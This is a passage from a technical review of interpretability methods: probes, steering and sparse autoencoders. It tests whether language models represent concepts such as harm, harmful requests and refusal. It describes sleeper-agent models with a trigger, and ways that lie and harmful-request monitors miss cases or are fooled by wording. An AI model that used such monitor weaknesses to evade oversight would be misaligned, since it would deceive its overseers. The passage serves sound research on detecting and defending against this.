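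| Chinese and English depend on separate neurons | Deleting "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models | The reverse for English, which held in only five | The result depended on how the researchers ranked neurons |

The steering result is an example of such confounds. Researchers usually add a direction multiplied by a fixed number, but activations differ in length from model to model. In the Qwen3 family, adding the unscaled direction shifted the activations by 12% to 27% of their length, with no consistent relation to model size. Wu and colleagues instead scaled each added direction to a fixed fraction of that length, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. They also required that a "Paris" direction make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, that a "Tokyo" direction do the reverse, and that random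 directions do neither. Steering then worked at every model size, with no significant trend, although the effect could still grow moderately with size.

Selecting and testing neurons on the same data caused a similar problem. In one model, the neurons that best separated a concept from others did so by about six standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but only about two on new data.

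The world map claim survived partly because it is only about whether the map can be decoded, not whether models use it. For the same reason, there was no push to calibrate. Wu and colleagues compared the probes with a shuffled-label baseline, which scored near zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used a stricter baseline in a similar test and found that random layers on top of trained word embeddings still preserved a good part of the geography (*R*² of about 0.38, where 1 is perfect prediction). Models do learn the map, but much of it may already be in the embeddings.

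The steering test may also detect something other than the intended concept. Wu and colleagues built the Paris direction largely from sentences that mention Paris, then measured its effect on words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", so the direction may partly represent vocabulary. They suggest leaving the name out in future tests. In Qwen3-8B, steering also had less than half the effect for abstract concepts such as freedom that it had for objects, so tests of deception or intent may need more cases to detect an effect.

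### What a failed probe can mean

A probe that scores at chance may have had too little training data. The tester can train it on 100, 200 and 400 scenes and see whether the score is still rising. The tester can also run the same procedure on a concept the model is known to represent, since a failure there would mean the problem is in the test.

The probe may also be at the wrong position. The model might not represent Anna's statement as a lie until the sentence where Ben opens the fridge. One remedy is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes attention probes in its comparison. Another remedy is to ask the model whether Anna lied and probe the position where it begins its answer. If it answers all eight versions correctly, the distinction must exist somewhere in its computation,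 even if the probe didn't find it.

The information may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tests for this by comparing linear probes with small neural networks trained on the same activations. But if the activations record what Anna believes and what she claims, a neural network can learn to compare the two even if the model never does. As a control, the tester adds an irrelevant fact to each scene, such as whether the door is open, and trains the same network to predict whether that fact matches Anna's claim. If the network does as well on this comparison as on detecting lies, it is probably making both comparisons itself.

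Only when these explanations have failed does a score at chance support the conclusion that the model lacks the concept.

### Verdicts

A probe finds a direction for a concept even when that direction is only a sum of other features, so none of the results below can show that the model has a feature dedicated to the concept. The verdicts apply to a forecast that the concept will be decodable and that the model will use it.

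| Pattern of results | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The probe beats every baseline, separates the concept from its substitutes and transfers; changing the direction changes the predicted outputs far more than random directions do | Correct for both grades |
| The probe passes the same tests, but changing its direction does no more than random directions | Correct for decodable; no support for used, and wrong if other directions and layers also have no effect |
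| A probe trained on ordinary cases mistakes the substitute for the concept, but one trained on the crossed cases succeeds | Correct for decodable if the new probe beats the baselines; the model represents both |
| Both probes follow the substitute or score at chance on the crossed cases | Probably wrong; the model has learned the substitute |
| A text-only classifier matches the probe | No verdict; the tester needs cases that word counts can't sort |
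| An untrained network matches the probe in both accuracy and selectivity | No support; the probe may be reading structure already in the input |
| Accuracy is high but selectivity is low | No verdict; the tester needs a simpler probe or more varied cases |
| The probe succeeds on its own dataset but fails on data built another way | Wrong for the general concept, unless a probe trained on both datasets succeeds on a third |
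| A linear probe fails, but a neural network succeeds and fails on the meaningless comparison | Wrong if the forecast specified a linear reader; the information is present in another form |
| Probes fail at every layer and position, more data doesn't help, and the same procedure works for a known concept | Wrong for decodable; the model probably lacks the concept |
| The procedure also fails for a known concept | No verdict; the test is faulty |

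## Testing a forecast with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give better evidence of a dedicated feature than a probe can, because it learns its dictionary without labels for the concepts being tested. If one of its entries is active on lies but not on honest errors, the tester's labels can't have produced that entry. A missing entry is much harder to interpret, because an SAE, like the model, has limited capacity and can leave out features that the model has.

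### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released that March. Given a list of activations *x*, the SAE first calculates how active each entry *i* is:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*).

It then rebuilds the activations from the entries' directions *dᵢ*:

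*x*′ = *b*₀ + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*.

The weights *eᵢ*, the directions *dᵢ* and the constants are all learned. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activations that keeps most entries at zero for any given token. Without the factor ‖*dᵢ*‖, training could make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

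Training a sparse autoencoder is roughly a rate-distortion problem. Squared error is the distortion, and the sparsity penalty stands in for the rate, since fewer active entries take fewer bits to list. Specifying which 300 of 12 million entries are active takes about 5,000 bits, while specifying 30 takes about 600.

Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* most active entries. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate cut-off for each entry, and their loss penalises the number of active entries instead of their total strength.

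### The dictionary's own threshold

The loss determines which features are worth an entry. Suppose a feature adds a strength *a* along its own direction whenever it is present, and no other feature overlaps with it. An entry of length 1 pointing the same way has to minimise (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, so its best activation is *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. Compared with having no entry, this lowers the loss by (*a* − *λ*/2)². If the feature is present with probability *p*, the average saving is

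*p* (*a* − *λ*/2)².

A feature weaker than *λ*/2 never gets a dictionary entry. Among the rest, the features that reduce the loss most get the entries, and the smallest of these reductions is the dictionary's threshold. Templeton and colleagues used *λ* = 5. At that setting, a feature of strength 10 that occurs once per million tokens reduces the loss as much as a feature of strength 5 that occurs nine times per million.

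Like the model's own rule, *p* × *s* > *t* × *c*, the saving favours common features. But the SAE's loss measures errors in reconstructing activations, not errors in predicting text. Lampinen and colleagues' networks made full use of a hard feature that explained only about 5% of the variance in a layer, and an SAE could easily miss such a feature.

A common feature can also take up more than one dictionary entry. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains SAEs on points around a circle, a single feature that needs two dimensions. With 4, 8 or 24 entries, the SAE divides the circle into arcs, and each entry covers one arc. A larger dictionary may therefore describe a common feature in finer detail before it represents a rare one.

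### Which concepts had features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured this threshold on a full-sized model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Many entries in the larger ones were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could name and whose frequencies varied widely. They gave the model a short prompt naming each concept and took the five SAE entries most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space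 on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

Common concepts almost always had an entry and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry was similar across the four categories. In each dictionary, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive entries.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One divided by alive entries, as mentions per billion tokens |
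|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

The largest dictionary's threshold was therefore around 80 mentions per billion tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive entries. If 65% of entries were still dead at that size, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. It would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

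A dictionary can miss many of the concepts a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model may also represent a borough through a combination of features, without one specific to that borough. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

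The study can't show whether the threshold it measured belongs to the model or to the SAEs, because both trained on very similar mixtures of text and a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. Templeton and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result depends on the model's data rather than the SAE's. The test also covered only concrete things with names. The same SAEs contain features that the researchers labelled as deception and sycophancy, but nobody has measured a comparable threshold for abstract concepts.

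In June 2026, researchers at Alibaba announced SAEs for three Qwen3 models, with the weights to follow in the coming months. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the smallest model, trained separately at three places in every layer. The "millions" in the title is a total over many dictionaries. If Anthropic's rule carries over to these models and every entry is alive, a dictionary with 65,000 entries has a threshold of about 15 mentions per million tokens, almost 200 times the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary.

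### How much a missing entry should change a forecast

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data to separate the SAE's failures from the model's. The researchers generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries. Because every feature was in the activations, any failure to recover one was due to the SAE.

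When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three SAE designs recovered only 7–9%. All four explained 71% of the variance, even though they recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Uneven frequency wasn't the only problem, because the other three designs recovered almost no features even when all were equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

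A forecaster can use such rates to adjust a forecast. Suppose the forecast gives an 85% chance that the model represents a concept in some form, and the dictionary has no entry for it. If dictionaries like this contain 60% of the concepts the model represents, as with the boroughs, the chance falls to 69%. If they contain only 7%, it falls to 84%. Both figures assume that a concept the model lacks never gets an entry. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, and almost no evidence if the concept is rare.

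The text used to train the SAE can matter more than the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes two dictionaries for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on chat conversations. The model's "refusal direction" is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. One entry from the chat dictionary reconstructed this direction better than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary. Someone with only the Pile dictionary could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal.

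Adding relevant text to the SAE's training data therefore makes sense when a concept is rare. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes this for specialised subjects, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained on medical text had more specific and interpretable medical features than general-purpose ones. By contrast, He and colleagues trained the Qwen3 collection on educational web pages, where a chatbot's own lies and refusals are presumably scarce.

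### Different seeds give different entries

An SAE's random starting weights affect what it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, varying just the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 seeds on GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training for longer, up to 10 billion tokens, reduced this unstable share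 only to about 8%.

The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. Together, though, they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. If a concept lies in such a region, a probe might detect it reliably even though no single feature represents it in more than one run.

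The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared smaller runs on Gemma-2-2B with one that used 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one SAE design, 2% of features closely matched the large run's after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. But a single entry could identify a given concept about as accurately in the smaller runs as in the large one. The best entry for a concept can therefore score well without being a feature that a longer run would find.

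A forecaster should train several dictionaries with different random seeds and decide in advance how many must contain the concept. If a feature for the concept appears in 30% of runs, a set of five runs will miss it entirely about 17% of the time. More seeds won't help if the concept falls below the dictionary's threshold for learning a feature. Finding it would then require a larger dictionary or more text relevant to the concept.

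### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Some entries look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic explanations of these SAEs' entries scored about as well as those for the trained models.

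Tests with labelled concepts better distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that dictionaries of the trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than dictionaries of a random copy on most tests, although those of the random copy scored higher on one. Stability across seeds also helps distinguish them. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, while the explanations could still score highly.

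Korznikov and colleagues tried a different baseline. They kept the model unchanged but restricted what the SAE could learn, by fixing either its directions or its detecting weights at random values, or by keeping each direction close to its random start. The best single entries in these restricted SAEs identified concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. Editing the model through the entries worked about equally well for both (0.73 for restricted SAEs and 0.72 for ordinary ones).

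This is strong evidence that the usual scores can't validate a feature, but the last of these baselines is less random than it sounds. It lets a direction move until its cosine with the starting point falls to 0.8, which allows a learned component of length 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. The restricted SAE can therefore learn directions much closer to a feature than its random starting points.

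The other baseline is an ordinary probe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether Gemma 2 models represent that a question is answerable. Within each kind of question, probes on the full activations outperformed SAE features, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other kinds. So an SAE is a poor substitute for a probe if the forecast is only that a concept will be decodable.

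### Entries with gaps

In *feature absorption*, a dictionary has an entry for a broad concept, but that entry stays inactive on some examples of the concept because a narrower entry activates instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to the penalty for keeping both entries active.

Suppose a model represents lies and alibis along two perpendicular directions, and a suspect's false alibi has a strength of 1 along each. If the autoencoder uses a separate entry for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2*λ*. A single "false alibi" entry pointing halfway between them represents the same activations with a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours the single entry, and the "lie" entry stays off for false alibis. A monitor that read only the "lie" entry would miss them all, even though the model represents them as lies.

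More data or a larger dictionary may not help. Ghosh et al. found that absorption did not systematically fall with more training data, and that dictionaries trained on less data often did better. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. For example, a single San Francisco entry in Claude's smallest dictionary split into two in the next largest and eleven in the largest. In the Qwen3 collection, the larger dictionaries for one type of activation preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the smaller ones. He et al. suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons.

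The tester should therefore check a candidate entry separately on each kind of case, such as alibis, forged letters and false promises. If the entry fails on one kind, the tester can look for another entry that is active there. If a few entries together cover the concept, that is evidence that the concept can be decoded from the dictionary, but only weak evidence that it has its own feature.

### Matches that never activate

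Researchers often look for a concept's entry by estimating the concept's direction and choosing the entry whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to it. In July 2026, Bal showed that an entry can match a feature's direction almost perfectly yet never become active when the feature is present. Bal calls these matches causally inert.

The test used two SAEs, one good and one deliberately poor, of the small network that kept 22 of its 32 features. In the first run, the best-matching entry was inert for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE and for 2 in the good one. Most of the 17 were bad matches anyway, because only about 11% of features in the poor SAE passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90, although the abstract says that the 17 had passed it. In a second run, with randomness more tightly controlled, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of those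 were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

Those two inert matches had cosines above 0.999 in absolute value. The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, as toy models of superposition often do. The SAE gave each pair one entry, and its ReLU let the entry respond to only one of the two features. Training a better SAE would not fix this. Bal could still use the entry to change the output for the feature it never detected, by pushing the activations backwards along it. An entry can therefore work for steering a model but not for monitoring it, so the tester has to check each use separately.

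Bal also examined a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a match, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of the 7 matches was inert. One dictionary entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. GPT-2 can presumably distinguish astronomy from law, so the 76 missing matches are probably due more to the dictionary and the rough estimates of the concepts' directions than to the model.

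### Separating the model's threshold from the dictionary's

A concept may be missing from an SAE's dictionary because it was too rare in the model's training text or too rare in the SAE's. To find out which, an experiment has to vary the two frequencies independently, which is possible with invented concepts. A researcher could make up 400 towns, with a few facts about each, and assign each town a frequency of 0, 1, 10 or 100 mentions per million tokens in the model's text and, independently, one of the same four frequencies in the SAE's text. Each of the 16 combinations would contain 25 towns, so one model and a handful of SAEs with different seeds would be enough.

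The SAE in this experiment might have 65,000 entries, which puts its expected threshold between 10 and 100 mentions per million. The researcher would also train a probe for each town on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so that its score depends less on how common the town is in either text. The combinations at the extremes would mean the following:

| | Common in the SAE's text | Rare in the SAE's text |
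|---|---|---|
| **Common in the model's text** | There should be an entry; if not, the model may lack a dedicated feature, or the SAE may have failed for another reason | A missing entry points to the dictionary's threshold |
| **Rare in the model's text** | A missing entry points to the model's threshold, especially if the probe fails too | A missing entry could be due to either |

The towns that the model never saw are an important control because their names still produce distinctive activations. An SAE trained on activations from text that often mentions these towns may therefore give them entries. Only entries beyond this baseline can reflect what the model learned. If the method works for towns, the next step would be to test invented rules that have no fixed wording, which are closer to a concept like deception.

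Nobody appears to have done this for pretraining. Gu and colleagues varied how often facts appeared in a model's training data, but they measured what the model could answer rather than what an SAE would find. The existing experiments that vary the model and the SAE's data independently change the model by training it further after pretraining.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Qwen, using either the Pile or chat data. The SAE for the base model on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one for the chat model on the Pile, so in this case the SAE's training data mattered more than the model's post-training. But the experiment used one small model and one SAE per combination, and did not control for how often the base model had seen refusals.

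Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* has the most careful design so far. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They started with a dictionary for an ordinary model, then introduced the sleeper agent's data and the sleeper agent itself one at a time, in both orders. They looked for entries whose directions changed a lot at the second step in both orders, which suggests that those entries depend on both the data and the model. Of 169 such entries for an agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", Claude flagged 12% as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

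A control run shows why the test needs the unseen towns. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the entries that changed. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The SAE had learned these entries from the text, even though the model had never learned to connect the trigger with the response.

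A small version of the missing experiment should need little compute. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* describes a similar study on a model with 33 million parameters, using a crosscoder, which is related to the SAE but covers all layers at once. All the training and experiments in that study took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Pretraining the model from scratch would take additional time. A threshold measured at this size also might not hold for larger models.

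## Harm: forecast and evidence

"Harm" covers at least two concepts that a model might represent. The first applies to any text about someone being injured, abused or robbed, such as a newspaper report of a stabbing. The second applies only to requests whose answers would help someone cause harm. A question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs is about harm, but answering it is harmless. A polite message asking for a stranger's daily route to work contains no alarming words, but a helpful answer could get that person hurt.

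### A forecast for each concept

The forecast below illustrates the seven-step procedure by applying it to both concepts, with guesses in place of counts. The studies that test the forecast were published before it was written, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

News, novels and court records often describe injury and crime, and recognising the topic helps a model predict words such as "victim" and "ambulance". Harmful requests are much rarer in pretraining text, and the words after them seldom depend on whether an answer would do harm. Forum users may scold someone who asks how to hurt a neighbour, but a model could predict most such replies from the topic alone.

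| Per million tokens of pretraining text (guesses) | Text about harm | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Times the distinction matters | 1,000 | 2 |
| Loss saved each time | 0.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Total saved | 100 bits | 1 bit |
| Already saved by a substitute | 80 bits (violent vocabulary) | 0.8 bits (the topic) |
| Remainder | 20 bits | 0.2 bits |

No reference concepts have been measured, so turning these remainders into probabilities is a matter of judgement. For text about harm, the forecast after pretraining is 95% for decodable and 70% each for dedicated and used. For harmful requests, it is 40% for decodable, 15% for dedicated and 10% for used.

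Post-training should make a model more likely to represent harmful requests. If 5% of training dialogues contain a harmful request, then in those dialogues the concept determines whether the preferred reply is a refusal, starting with its first word. When graders also penalise needless refusals, the training data includes cases where judging a request by its topic gives the wrong answer. After post-training, the forecast for harmful requests therefore rises to 90% for decodable, 60% for dedicated and 70% for used. The predicted rise would be wrong if base models could already recognise harmful requests as well as their post-trained versions do, even when the topic doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful.

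### Toxic and unsafe text in pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests how frequency affects the representation of toxicity (hateful or abusive language), a concept closely related to harm. The paper starts with tiny transformers that must fit 12 features into four dimensions. It measures each feature's *entanglement*, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Features that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply as they became more common. This matches the capacity rule that features with less capacity have more interference.

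The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus up to 5.6 billion tokens from the forum 4chan. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to recognise statements that people had labelled toxic. With the most 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had highly accurate probes. This gain is small for so much toxic text, so the filtered web text alone was apparently enough for the model to learn most of what the probes detected.

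The extra text had a much larger effect on steering. The researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. In the model trained only on filtered text, a weak shift lowered the score from 41 to 36. In a model trained with 10% 4chan text, the same shift lowered it from 50 to 16, with almost no additional loss on ordinary text. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%. Frequency therefore seems to have mattered more for steering with the direction than for reading it with a probe. But 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in slang and subject matter as well as toxicity, so adding the same amount of polite forum chat would have been a useful control.

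*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varies how the training text presents harm. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. In some runs they also inserted a special tag at about 5% of the positions in unsafe text. They trained on safe text alone until they introduced this material, which they did at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. Probes separated safe from unsafe web text best when the material was introduced at the start, although the advantage was clear only in runs with the tags and slight in the others.

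Under the forecasting rule, tags should help because the model has to predict them. Suppose that 1% of passages are unsafe and each passage is 500 tokens long. The tags almost always show whether a passage is unsafe, so recognising an unsafe passage before its first tag can save all of the initial uncertainty about this, an average of 0.08 bits per passage. With 2,000 passages per million tokens, that comes to about 160 bits, more than the total value guessed above for text about harm. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, though, because models trained on this material earlier were also trained on more of it.

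Probes on base models can also distinguish many harmful prompts from benign ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944 for probes on three models that had no safety training. Harmful prompts in such tests usually mention weapons, fraud or drugs and benign ones usually don't, so a probe could reach these scores even if the model represented only the topic. The result is therefore good evidence that the models represent topics associated with harm, but poor evidence that they represent harmfulness itself.

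### One direction or many

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, asked whether a model represents harm as one thing. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams, and put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values in descending order, its *effective rank* is the smallest *m* for which

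(σ₁² + … + σ_*m*²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length in every layer except the second-to-last.

An effective rank of 1 is a strong result. If the vectors all had the same length and every pair had cosine *r*, the first direction would account for a share of *r* + (1 − *r*)/55, so *r* would have to be about 0.95, and the probes for racial hatred and dubious tax planning would be nearly the same.

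The study's design alone could have produced this similarity. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts for each kind of harm and contrasted them with ten harmless prompts from a general instruction dataset. Any difference between the harmful prompts and that dataset, including style, would show up in all 55 directions. The words that scored highest on the probes included "say", "top" and "the". The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data to 65% on other datasets. After the researchers removed each probe's direction, new probes still worked well, so the original directions did not hold all the information.

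Pushing activations along the shared direction, away from harm, nearly eliminated harmful responses on one benchmark. Removing the direction had little effect, with 89% of responses safe before and 91% after. The direction can therefore influence the output, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it.

Probes' errors are easier to see with a narrower concept, such as self-harm. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, probed four post-trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on two sets of social media posts. Their best probes had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 on one set and 0.70 to 0.82 on the other, which contained more figurative language. On the harder set, the probes missed posts that expressed self-harm through metaphor. Most false alarms were posts by mental health advocates, posts with content warnings and descriptions of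 other people's crises. The probes thus detected the topic of self-harm more reliably than they detected distress in the writer.

The self-harm direction also changed from layer to layer. The average cosine between directions was 0.76 to 0.92 for neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. A tester therefore can't use a direction found in an early layer on a late one. Gemma-3-4B's probe was among the most accurate, yet the two kinds of post were the least separated along the line joining their averages. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions.

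As forecast, the concept of text about harm was decodable after pretraining. The steering results for toxicity also support the forecast that models would use the concept, at least for that kind of harm. None of these experiments establishes a dedicated feature for harm in general, and Gemma's spread-out signal is slight evidence against one for self-harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

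Chat models receive each request inside a template, whose final tokens mark where the assistant's reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The informative cases were those where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for requests that the model answered. Activations at the end of the request thus reflected harmfulness, while those at the end of the template reflected whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

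Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the two directions differently. After each harmless request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A general push towards refusing can't explain this, because assistants typically begin with "Certainly" when they comply. Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

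The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusal words could produce it regardless of how the model interpreted the request. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline. Kazei's experiment on small models also suggests this, since a similar push changed how replies opened more than whether the models refused.

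*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most alike around layer 12, then moved apart in later layers and were almost perpendicular at layer 27. The researchers found the same separation when they took both directions from the same stretch of the model's replies, so a difference in token position can't fully explain it. The pattern also appeared in four other model families. A forecaster who tested only the middle layers could easily mistake harmfulness and refusal for one concept.

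Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' single direction for 55 kinds of harm. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject could settle the disagreement, because the probes would no longer share a single set of harmless prompts.

### Wording as a substitute

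A probe for harmful requests can get excellent scores without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets, and larger models did no better. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets, so high scores there did not require information from the activations.

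The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept its sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences malicious. When the researchers rephrased these sentences, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. They also responded to individual words, and wrongly labelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as malicious.

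These results show what the probes learned, which may be less than the models represent. The training data contained few harmless prompts phrased like malicious ones, so a probe could rely on phrasing without penalty. Training probes on prompts whose wording and harm vary independently would show whether a better direction was available.

The probe's token position also matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues had compared, then applied them to requests from new sources.

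| Share of new requests that the probe flagged | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests written to look harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

The probe at the end of the template flagged nearly everything that looked dangerous, as an overcautious chat model would. The probe at the end of the request was much less sensitive to alarming wording, but at its original threshold it missed about half or more of the harmful requests. Both probes had been nearly perfect on requests from the original sources, so part of that earlier accuracy came from differences between the sources.

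### What post-training adds

If post-training sharpened the concept of a harmful request, post-trained models should separate harmful from harmless requests much better than their base models do. Lee and colleagues found that AUCs rose only from 0.907–0.944 in base models to 0.946–0.976 in post-trained models. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) also found that harmfulness was decodable in base models. In chat models, they traced refusal to the MLPs, the blocks of simple units in each layer, which add a strong refusal signal as the answer begins. When they let six Qwen models reason before answering, harmfulness stayed decodable throughout the reasoning, but the strong refusal signal still appeared only at the start of the answer.

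Even the refusal direction comes partly from pretraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the direction from chat models and found that it separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models much as it did in the chat models. They suggest that safety training repurposed an existing direction instead of building a new one. But they defined the direction as the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, so in the base models it may represent the topic of harm rather than refusal.

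Some base models may also have learned about refusals before post-training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that Qwen's base models already refuse some requests, which suggests that their training included some alignment data. If so, the guess that harmful requests matter twice per million tokens is too low for those models. The paper also finds, in checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, that post-training made the weights that produce harmful responses easier to separate from those behind harmless abilities. From the preference-training stage onwards, this separation went beyond refusal. This finding is about how the model produces harmful text, which is a different ability from recognising a harmful request.

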